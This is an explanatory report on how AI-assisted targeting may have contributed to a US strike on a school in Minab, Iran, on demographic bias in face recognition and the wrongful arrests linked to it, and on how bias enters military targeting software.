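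Commercially available satellite images show that the site had become a school. The United States was almost certainly responsible, although its government has not publicly accepted this. Experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk, a missile that no other country in the war is known to operate. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible.

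The reports of the 2019 note, the old database entry and the bypassed alerts rely on unnamed sources. Several news organisations have reported parts of the same story. The Washington Post, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished, also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. This agreement makes the story somewhat more credible, but less than it seems to, because the reporters may have spoken to the same officials.

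A United Nations fact-finding mission gives a partly different account. It concluded that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true if that intelligence pointed to a place that the database still listed as military, though nobody has reported such a connection. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The State Department does not consider the report credible, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

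It is not known whether AI played any part in selecting this target. People involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the school's site was entered with its old classification into the Maven Smart System, the software that merges intelligence for American commanders, and then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. It isn't clear whether an algorithm made the recommendation or whether planners made it themselves and used Maven only to store and organize information. The Guard's navy was already high on Central Command's list, so staff might have picked the site without any software. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, which runs inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it is not known whether the school was one of them. Just Security notes that officials thought an error by an AI targeting tool was unlikely.

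The officials' complaint about AI is that people trusted it too much. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials and Palantir could both be right, because a program can do everything in its contract while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform.

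Other checks had also weakened. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

### The death toll and the inquiry

There is still no final count of the dead from the airstrike on an Iranian school. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (Pfeiffer, 2026) gives figures from Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* cites what Iranian authorities told The New York Times in March.

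| Origin of the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Drop Site News, in Pfeiffer | At least 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian officials, in The Straits Times | More than 150 | Around 120 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, in Gulf News | 168 | Most |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | No separate figure |
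| Iranian state media, in The New Arab | 182 | 168 |

The number 168 appears once for everyone who died and once for the children alone, so someone has probably confused the two. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, objected in March that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any toll. That is less true now that Human Rights Watch has matched some names on lists of the dead to body bags and caskets, and Drop Site News has done its own interviews. A breakdown from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, comes to the same 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. It appears in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* by Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet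 with an obvious interest in the subject. A toll of around 156 looks the best supported for now.

The Pentagon has not released its findings. It opened a formal investigation in March, and officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff they intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release it. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would publish when the time came, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查* (惠, 2026). Mehr's article also describes the investigation as open.

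Lawyers disagree about how serious an offence it is to attack on the basis of old data. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target includes checking how old the intelligence is, and Just Security finds it hard to see how the strike met that duty. Iran could not keep American satellites from seeing a fixed building, and even unclassified images showed its new use. But Just Security doubts that the strike was a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. The UN mission thinks it was a war crime, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. If commanders bypassed the alerts that CNN's sources described, they knew that much of their data was old, which is some evidence of recklessness but doesn't show that anyone knew this particular building was a school.

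### When no algorithm makes a mistake

Suppose that Maven did help to select the school and worked exactly as Palantir intended. Staff would have entered a site that records listed as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard. The war plan called for targets belonging to the Guard's navy, so the software would have put the site on the list. Engineers could test the ranking program for months without finding the error, because it was in the site's entry.

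An outdated record can lead to a strike on the wrong target even without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Software lets staff act on more old entries before anyone checks them. If, hypothetically, one entry in 200 is wrong, officers who prepare 50 targets have about a one in five chance of including at least one bad entry. With 1,000 targets, they should expect five. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, after Maven had reduced the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

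Merging sources may also make an old entry seem more reliable than it is. An analyst who opens the original file can see when it was last checked. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of input, and its display may show the same entry as just another military site. Just Security warns that software could give an old mistake a false appearance of analytical confidence. A printed list can also make an old entry seem reliable. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complains that the school was on lists of "verified targets".

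Minab probably counts as a case of poor data, because on the officials' account a corrected entry would have kept the school off the list. The UN mission's account makes this less certain, since a report of a commander at the site might have led planners to target it anyway. Human control may also have failed, because if commanders bypassed the alerts, somebody had a chance to stop the strike and didn't.

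Software can also help find outdated records. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send doubtful sites to a person for review. Both measures are sensible, but they produce more alerts, and the target platform already had alerts about old data in February.

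## Does face recognition make more mistakes about some people?

Many face recognition systems wrongly match women, younger people and people from some ethnic groups more often than other people. The gap can be a hundredfold or too small to measure, depending on the algorithm and the match threshold. Unbalanced training data are one likely cause.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Software first finds the face in a picture, then turns and scales it to a standard position and size. A model converts the face into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the model so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce different ones. The software then calculates how similar two templates are and gives the result as a score.

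Face recognition algorithms score matches on arbitrary scales. One algorithm used by British police gives scores between 0 and 1, while its planned replacement gave scores as high as 18,922 in a test. A "93% match" therefore doesn't mean a 93% chance of having the right person, and the right person may not be in the database.

A one-to-one check compares a face with a single photograph, such as the one in a traveller's passport at a border gate. A one-to-many search compares it with every photograph in a database. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a large study of demographic differences in face recognition. Patrick Grother, who tests face algorithms at NIST, explained at the time that failing to match someone in a one-to-one check may only mean that a phone stays locked, whereas a false positive in a search puts the wrong person on a list for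 further scrutiny.

Police choose how many candidates a retrospective search returns and whether to require a minimum similarity score. Without a minimum, the search returns the closest faces even if the person isn't in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. A live system searches a much smaller watchlist, but does so for everyone who walks past the camera.

Larger databases produce more false positives. If a single comparison of two strangers gives a false match with probability *f*, a search of *N* photographs gives at least one with probability

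1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If *f* is one in a million, a search of a 1,000-person watchlist has a 0.1% chance of a false match, and a search of 180,000 photographs has a 16% chance. With 19 million photographs, a false match is almost certain. The formula treats a search as many separate comparisons, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that some algorithms don't work that way.

### Why the errors differ

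According to NIST, misses depend strongly on picture quality. For example, a camera that underexposes dark skin will cause more misses among dark-skinned people. False positives differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because some algorithms give photos of two different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. This can happen when the training data contain too few faces from a group, so the model is worse at distinguishing its members. If police use one score threshold for everybody, people from that group will be wrongly matched more often.

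In *Face Recognition*, a talk to engineers, Grother (2026) gave results for one current algorithm comparing men aged 20 to 35, with the same match threshold for every country. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550, or 15 times as often. It almost never matched a man from Poland with a man from Ghana. The people falsely matched are therefore mostly those who share the age, sex and origin of the person police are looking for.

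### The test of Britain's police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. Police forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the algorithm used in these searches, a product of the German company Cognitec.

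The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes its test design in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. Any match in the searches where it was absent was a false positive.

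With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The problem was with searches for people who weren't in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
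| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At the 0.80 setting, 9.9% of searches for Black women gave a false positive, about 100 times the rate for white women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the figure for Black people as a whole hides a large difference between the sexes. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). The exact ratios are uncertain because the laboratory had only 60 Black women to test, and the 9.9% could easily be five percentage points too high or too low. However, the gap between Black and white women is very unlikely to be due to chance.

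A strict threshold removed the false positives but not all the differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

In these searches, a false positive harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the unknown person in the crime-scene picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up about 69% of the people searched for but only 29% of the wrong candidates. Black women would make up 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the wrong candidates. These figures assume the evenly balanced database used in the test, and a real database would not have that balance.

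### What police did with the results

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises the police inspectorate's November 2026 report, dates both the notice to forces and the reversal to November 2024.

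The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* reports a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting when the right person is in the database. The laboratory's results suggest that this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

The forces' complaint was reasonable, because a higher threshold also removes correct matches. But in the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in 100, whereas police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Many of the results police lost were probably either wrong or based on pictures too poor to get a high score. Nobody has published how many of each there were, so we can't tell how much useful evidence the stricter setting removed.

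The police's data regulator, the ICO, was also unaware of the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it complains that nobody had told it, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*.

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer both look at every potential match, and that police treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm. It was due to be tested in police work in early 2026, but the Home Office now expects forces to get it from 2027 (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The inspectorate could not establish whether the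 bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but it found officers who had acted on matches without further enquiries.

### A small gap in a large crowd

Suppose a live camera scans 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. The false positive rate is 0.01% for group A and 0.05% for group B, so the camera wrongly flags nine people from A and five from B. Group B makes up a tenth of the crowd but receives over a third of the false alarms. Police need to publish error rates for each group because the overall rate of 0.014% is close to group A's and doesn't show that group B's is much higher.

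Face recognition can produce very few false alarms at strict settings. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live face recognition alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the British Parliament's science office. According to the force's annual report, eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. Ten people are too few to measure a difference between groups reliably, and the expected share of Black people among them depends on who walked past the cameras.

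Rates of correct identification can also differ between groups. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that Essex Police paused its live cameras after a study found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that the system identified 50.7% of the people on its watchlist and that wrong identifications were extremely rare. A white person on the watchlist was more likely to pass unnoticed than a Black person on it, a difference that counting only false positives would miss.

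### From a wrong match to an arrest

In October 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Five months later, a Michigan State Police examiner ran a poor-quality still from the shop's security video through a face search. The results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor. The contractor, who had seen only the video of the theft, picked Williams.

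Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he put the still next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. By his account, a detective said that the computer must have got it wrong. Police released him on bond, and prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and changes to its rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, and a warrant requires independent evidence, as Eurasia Review notes. They also may not put a person in a photo line-up just because a search returned their picture. The city agreed to review earlier cases in which officers used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants.

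The rule on line-ups matters because a witness's choice after a face search is not independent of the search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, explains the problem in a later lawsuit. The software picks an innocent person because they look like the culprit. Police then fill the line-up with people who look like the innocent person, not the culprit. The witness sees one face that closely resembles the culprit's and several that resemble it less, so they will probably choose the one the software picked.

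The same thing may have happened to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that when the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, was investigating the sale of a stolen car in April 2025, its software identified Richardson as an "85 percent match". The only other investigative step on record was a photo line-up. Time cards showed that Richardson was at work 400 miles away at the time of the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, and he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor.

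The same office ran the search in the case of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that an officer photographed the security video with a mobile phone. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned from the camera, yet the software reported a 93% match. The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived about 300 miles away. Police did not check the account the suspect had used to order food, according to the ACLU's lawsuit.

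In another Jacksonville case, the software was probably right, and a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the arrest. A sex offender had copied two photographs of a supermarket manager from Facebook and sent them to an undercover officer while posing as the man in them. The search identified the manager and police arrested him, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

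Counts of these arrests are low and vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The ACLU counted 14 in April and at least 15 in June, going back to 2019. Both counts include only known cases, so they leave out people who plead guilty or never learn about the search. British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but they keep poor records of their searches.

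The New York Times noted in 2023 that the first six people in the United States known to have reported such false accusations were all Black. One would expect this if the software were biased, but it doesn't prove bias, because the number of arrests also depends on whose photographs are in the databases, which crimes police investigate with face recognition and how carefully they check the results.

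### How much do better algorithms help?

The industry attributes these problems to old or poor algorithms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that, in NIST's 2019 tests, the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives. The association argues that no developer could have achieved this if bias were inherent in the technology.

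Newer evidence supports much of this. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, and current algorithms found it when given pictures of him taken up to 17 years later, including one in full profile. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm that British police are due to receive from the French company Idemia, using the same volunteers and essentially the same database. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the algorithm found the right person every time and produced no false positives for any group.

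At looser settings the differences returned but were much smaller. With a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 2%, the rate was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for white people, a gap that could be due to chance. The rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. A very strict threshold caused more misses, and Black women were again the worst affected. The Home Office describes the new algorithm as "without bias", which is true of the test at the right settings but too strong as a general statement.

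Whether the result will hold in police work depends partly on picture quality. In the laboratory's photographs, the volunteers' faces were in focus and their eyes were about 200 pixels apart, but police often have worse pictures. British inspectors found officers searching with blurred images and frames containing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother warns that comparing very low-resolution faces can give high scores to strangers, and this can also happen when a head is turned far from the camera. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures, so they can't assume that the threshold range that gave perfect results in the test is right for security video.

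Britain's database also holds over 100 times as many photographs as the test's did. If false positives grew as in the formula above, Cognitec's rate of 2.7% at 0.80 would rise to about 94%. That is almost certainly too high, since only 56% of real searches returned any potential match, but it shows that a result from 180,000 photographs is a poor guide to the rate with 19 million. Idemia had no false positives in 3,914 searches, but its true rate could still be nearly 0.1%, which by the same formula would become about 8% in the full database. The laboratory also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores were as high as those for two pictures of one person.

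Cases in Florida show that police can use a leading company's software and still arrest the wrong person when the picture is bad or the culprit isn't in the database. Jacksonville's sheriff's office uses a system with about 40 million photographs and algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update. The version may differ from the British one, and the Florida cases don't provide an error rate.

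Better algorithms are worth having, and British police could have reduced the bias sooner by keeping the higher threshold. At most, the tests show that a good algorithm at a suitable threshold makes few errors on good pictures, with small differences between groups. To show the same for ordinary police searches, testers would have to search the full database using the kinds of pictures police actually submit.

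### Two ways to be fair

Police could want a face recognition system to be fair in at least two ways. Innocent people could have the same chance of a false alarm whatever group they belong to, or alerts could be equally likely to be right for every group. If the share of people who are wanted differs between groups, a system that makes mistakes generally can't achieve both while also finding the same share of wanted people in each group.

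Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups walk past a camera. Of these, 50 people in group A and 10 in group B are on the watchlist. The camera finds 80% of those on the watchlist from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 8 |
| **With equal false positive rates** | | |
| Innocent people flagged | 10 (0.1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80% | 44% |
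| **With equally reliable alerts** | | |
| Innocent people flagged | 10 (0.1%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80% | 80% |

If the error rates are equal for both groups, most alerts about people from group B are wrong. To make alerts equally reliable, the system must flag only two innocent people from group B. An innocent person from group A is then five times as likely to be stopped as one from group B.

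The reason lies in the formula for the share of correct alerts. Call that share *p*, and let *b*, *d* and *f* again stand for the base rate, the share of wanted people found and the false positive rate. Rearranging gives

*f* = *d* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If two groups have the same *d* and *p* but different *b*, their *f* must also differ, unless the system never flags an innocent person. In that case, *f* is zero and *p* is 100% for both groups.

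This conflict became well known through COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides had measured something real, but in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that the two kinds of fairness could not both hold, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

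For face searches, equal false positive rates seem the better goal. An innocent person's chance of being stopped shouldn't depend on how many people of the same ethnicity are on a watchlist, especially since past policing helps determine who is on it. Officers still need to know how reliable an alert is, but they can check less reliable alerts more carefully before they act. The conflict is also easier to reduce in face searches than in predicting crime, because a better algorithm can bring false matches close to zero for everyone, while nobody knows how to predict reoffending nearly as accurately.

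## How does bias enter military targeting?

Laboratories have measured how often face recognition produces false matches for people in different groups. Comparable figures for military targeting systems are not public, so concern about bias in targeting rests mostly on legal analysis, hypothetical cases, past military practices and tests of civilian software.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has published the most detailed accounts. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) explains where the bias comes from. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers the legal consequences. It draws on a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented attacks, so most of its examples are hypothetical.

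### Society, development and use

Both publications trace bias to three sources. Blanchard and Bruun regard society as the ultimate source, because data reflect its inequalities. They imagine a dataset that correctly lists the terrorist cells an armed force has targeted in a region. If the force watched some places or groups more closely than others, it found more cells there, and software trained on the list will flag the same ones again. Oakland's drug records were skewed in the same way.

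Developers add bias through the labels, proxies and goals they choose. Workshop participants discussed a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, whose makers had trained it to spare anyone with both arms above their head. The participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. Surrender is also rare, so developers have few examples for training the software to recognize other ways of surrendering.

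Bias can also appear during use, because war changes the population a system encounters. SIPRI cites a rise in the share of people with disabilities from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. Software trained on pre-war data would make more mistakes about this group. This problem overlaps with brittleness, but not every loss of performance is bias. For example, fog that hides everyone equally makes a system perform worse without making it unfair to any group.

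### Proxies for being a fighter

Members of armed groups often wear no uniform, so software that looks for them has to rely on proxies such as age, sex, location, phone use and contacts. Each can have an innocent explanation. A man who often phones a known fighter may belong to the same group or be the fighter's brother. Bruun and Bo, who summarised SIPRI's findings for a Red Cross blog, give the example of prepaid phone cards, which migrant workers may use as heavily as fighters do.

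Targeting software can single out a group through proxies, even if nobody specified that group. In a hypothetical town, 100 fighters meet near the bus station, where 300 migrant workers also lodge. The software flags any man of fighting age who uses a prepaid phone and is often near the station, so it can flag migrant workers as well as fighters.

| | Men of fighting age | Flagged | Share flagged |
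|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Migrant workers | 300 | 243 | 81% |
| Other civilians | 2,100 | 42 | 2% |

Only 22% of the flagged men are fighters. Migrant workers are one in eight of the civilian men but 85% of the civilians flagged, although the software has no data on nationality. An analyst might overestimate how much the second sign adds to the first, because both signs can follow from being a migrant worker. Deleting sensitive characteristics from the data therefore doesn't remove the bias, as Blanchard and Bruun also warn.

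Software can also mistake disability, dress or custom for signs of a threat. According to SIPRI's report, a system with little data on people with sensory or intellectual impairments may treat their shouting or failure to respond as hostile. Software that counts camouflage as uniform would flag farmers in army-surplus jackets. Men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating a wedding, and a religious gathering around a building may resemble the traffic around a temporary command centre.

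### Men of military age

Armed forces used age and sex as proxies long before they had AI. MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012) describes American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men whose characteristics matched those of terrorists. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, officials routinely used the term "military-age male" although military doctrine did not define it. In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require biometric scans of any male between 15 and 70.

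The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* cites the newspaper as saying that this method allowed an adviser to claim that strikes had caused no collateral deaths for nearly a year. The office that oversees American intelligence agencies later contradicted the newspaper's report, stating that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the government did not deem everyone near a target to be a combatant (ODNI, 2016). The newspaper relied on unnamed officials and the denial came four years later, so it is hard to tell whether the report was wrong or the practice had changed.

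The reported rule was for counting the dead, not choosing whom to attack, but developers could use the resulting records as training data. Suppose strikes killed 100 men, 40 of them fighters, and the records list all 100 as combatants. Developers use those records to label drone footage, then train a classifier on it. The classifier learns what the 100 had in common, which is mostly that they were adult men in certain places. It may then mark any such man as a combatant, and a test based on the same records would count this as correct, as with the lorries parked beside missile launchers. Somebody would have to find out who the dead men were to correct the labels.

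It isn't publicly known whether any armed force has trained software on such records. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, warns that programmers could write the assumptions behind signature strikes into a weapon. Acheson also cites reports that the human check on Lavender's targets amounted to confirming that they were male.

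### People the software misses

Bias can also cause software to overlook people. A system trained only on pictures of male fighters may miss female ones. SIPRI's report sets this case aside as a military problem rather than a humanitarian one. But it seems to be a humanitarian problem too, because an attacker the software misses at a checkpoint may kill civilians as well as soldiers.

The greater concern in the report is that software will fail to count some civilians before an attack. If the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, the system may not detect wheelchair users near the target. If it uses phone signals to estimate how many people are present, it will miss those without phones, who are likely to be the poorest.

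Tests of software for self-driving cars show that such gaps can be large. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of images. On average, they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and they did significantly worse on children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. Miss rates were similar for women and men, and for people with light and dark skin. But *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier research in which detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often.

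These figures do not apply directly to a military drone, which films from above and at a greater distance. But a similar gap would distort estimates of how many people an attack would put at risk. If a detector missed 10% of adults and 30% of children, it would count 90 people at an office with 100 adults and 70 at a school with 100 pupils. A commander comparing the two counts would think fewer people were at risk at the school.

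### Which differences are bias?

Targeting means treating some people and objects differently from others, as the law requires. Some experts therefore use "bias" neutrally to mean any tilt towards a feature. In this sense, a weapon built to find one type of enemy tank is biased and should be. Others reserve the word for unfair treatment of groups of people. Blanchard and Bruun argue that confusion between these meanings partly explains disputes among diplomats, such as whether bias can ever be desirable. They recommend the definition based on unfairness.

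People who agree on a definition of bias can still disagree about whether software should use a feature that helps identify fighters but also singles out a group. If 98% of an armed group's fighters are men, software that ignores sex loses useful evidence and will probably flag more civilian women. Someone who mainly wants to minimize the total number of mistakes would keep sex in the model, but others would object that civilian men would then be more likely than civilian women to be wrongly flagged, through nothing they had done.

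SIPRI's report offers a test for arbitrary distinctions, which it takes from human rights law. A distinction is arbitrary if it:

- treats people unfavourably
- treats them worse than others in a relevantly similar situation
- depends on an identifiable characteristic, such as age or sex
- lacks an objective and reasonable justification

A civilian man and a civilian woman have the same protection from attack, so the dispute is about what justifies treating them differently. A statistical connection between a trait and fighting seems a good enough reason to look at someone more closely, but not to attack them. People become lawful targets by belonging to a fighting force or taking part in the fighting, not by resembling people who do. Using a trait can therefore be appropriate when software chooses where to point a camera, but a bias when the software helps decide whom to kill.

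Some experts whom SIPRI cites think humanitarian law gives armed forces broad discretion over target profiles. According to SIPRI, that discretion doesn't extend to criteria that are unreasonable and cause foreseeable, systematic errors. This limit is useful because it also covers criteria that don't mention a group, such as use of a prepaid phone. But to apply it, an armed force has to measure its errors for each group.

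Acheson objects that bias need not be a mistake, since a government could deliberately program software to attack people with certain markers. SIPRI's 2025 definition excludes this case because it covers only unintended bias. That is a weakness if the aim is to protect civilians, who face the same danger whether or not the bias is intended.

### When bias breaks the law

Bias can undermine the legal principle of distinction by causing a system to misidentify civilians as fighters. An autonomous weapon would then attack them directly, whereas a decision-support system harms them only if somebody acts on its output. Some experts find very general target profiles hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object in context. Workshop participants broadly agreed that armed forces could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon against people if it could not recognise local ways of surrendering.

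Bias can distort a proportionality assessment by causing software to undercount civilians. Suppose software uses phone signals to estimate that six civilians are near a target, but it misses eight others who have no phones. The commander then weighs the military advantage against harm to fewer than half of the civilians at risk. This doesn't automatically make the attack unlawful, because legality depends on what the commander could reasonably have foreseen. The error is harder to excuse if the armed force knows that many households in the district have no phone.

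In their SIPRI report, Bruun and Bo particularly emphasize the duty to take precautions. Breaching this duty doesn't require intent, and they argue that negligence may be enough. If officers act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or verifying the target further, Bruun and Bo would treat this as a failure of precautions, not of distinction.

The rule on precautions also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. According to SIPRI, armed forces must consider the whole civilian population, including differences in age, sex, ethnicity and disability. For AI, this arguably means developers must choose data and proxies that fit the place where the system will operate, and users must have time to check its output against other sources. Leaving a group out of the data would show a failure of care, and relying only on Western media might too.

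States have not accepted all of this, and SIPRI asks them to clarify whether precautions must include deliberate checks for bias. Bruun and Bo also point out that improving the data by collecting more information about local people may mean more surveillance of them.

Humanitarian law also bans "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar criteria. The ban clearly protects people held by a party to the conflict, such as prisoners of war, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to choosing targets. If it does, using software that systematically overlooked a minority could violate the ban as well as the rule of proportionality.

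### How little the public can check

A strike in Syria in 2019 shows how hard it is to investigate these risks from outside. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

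Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The case isn't evidence of bias. The software correctly found a vehicle, and any error was in how people identified it. Comparing this strike with others would require records of what the software flagged and who turned out to be a civilian.

Those records are secret or may not exist. The number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified, according to Shabibi. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the US department, when asked about reported AI-aided strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

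### Language models in a simulated war

Researchers outside armed forces can at least test commercial models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with the language models GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5 from Google and LLaMA-3.1 from Meta. Newer models have since replaced all three.

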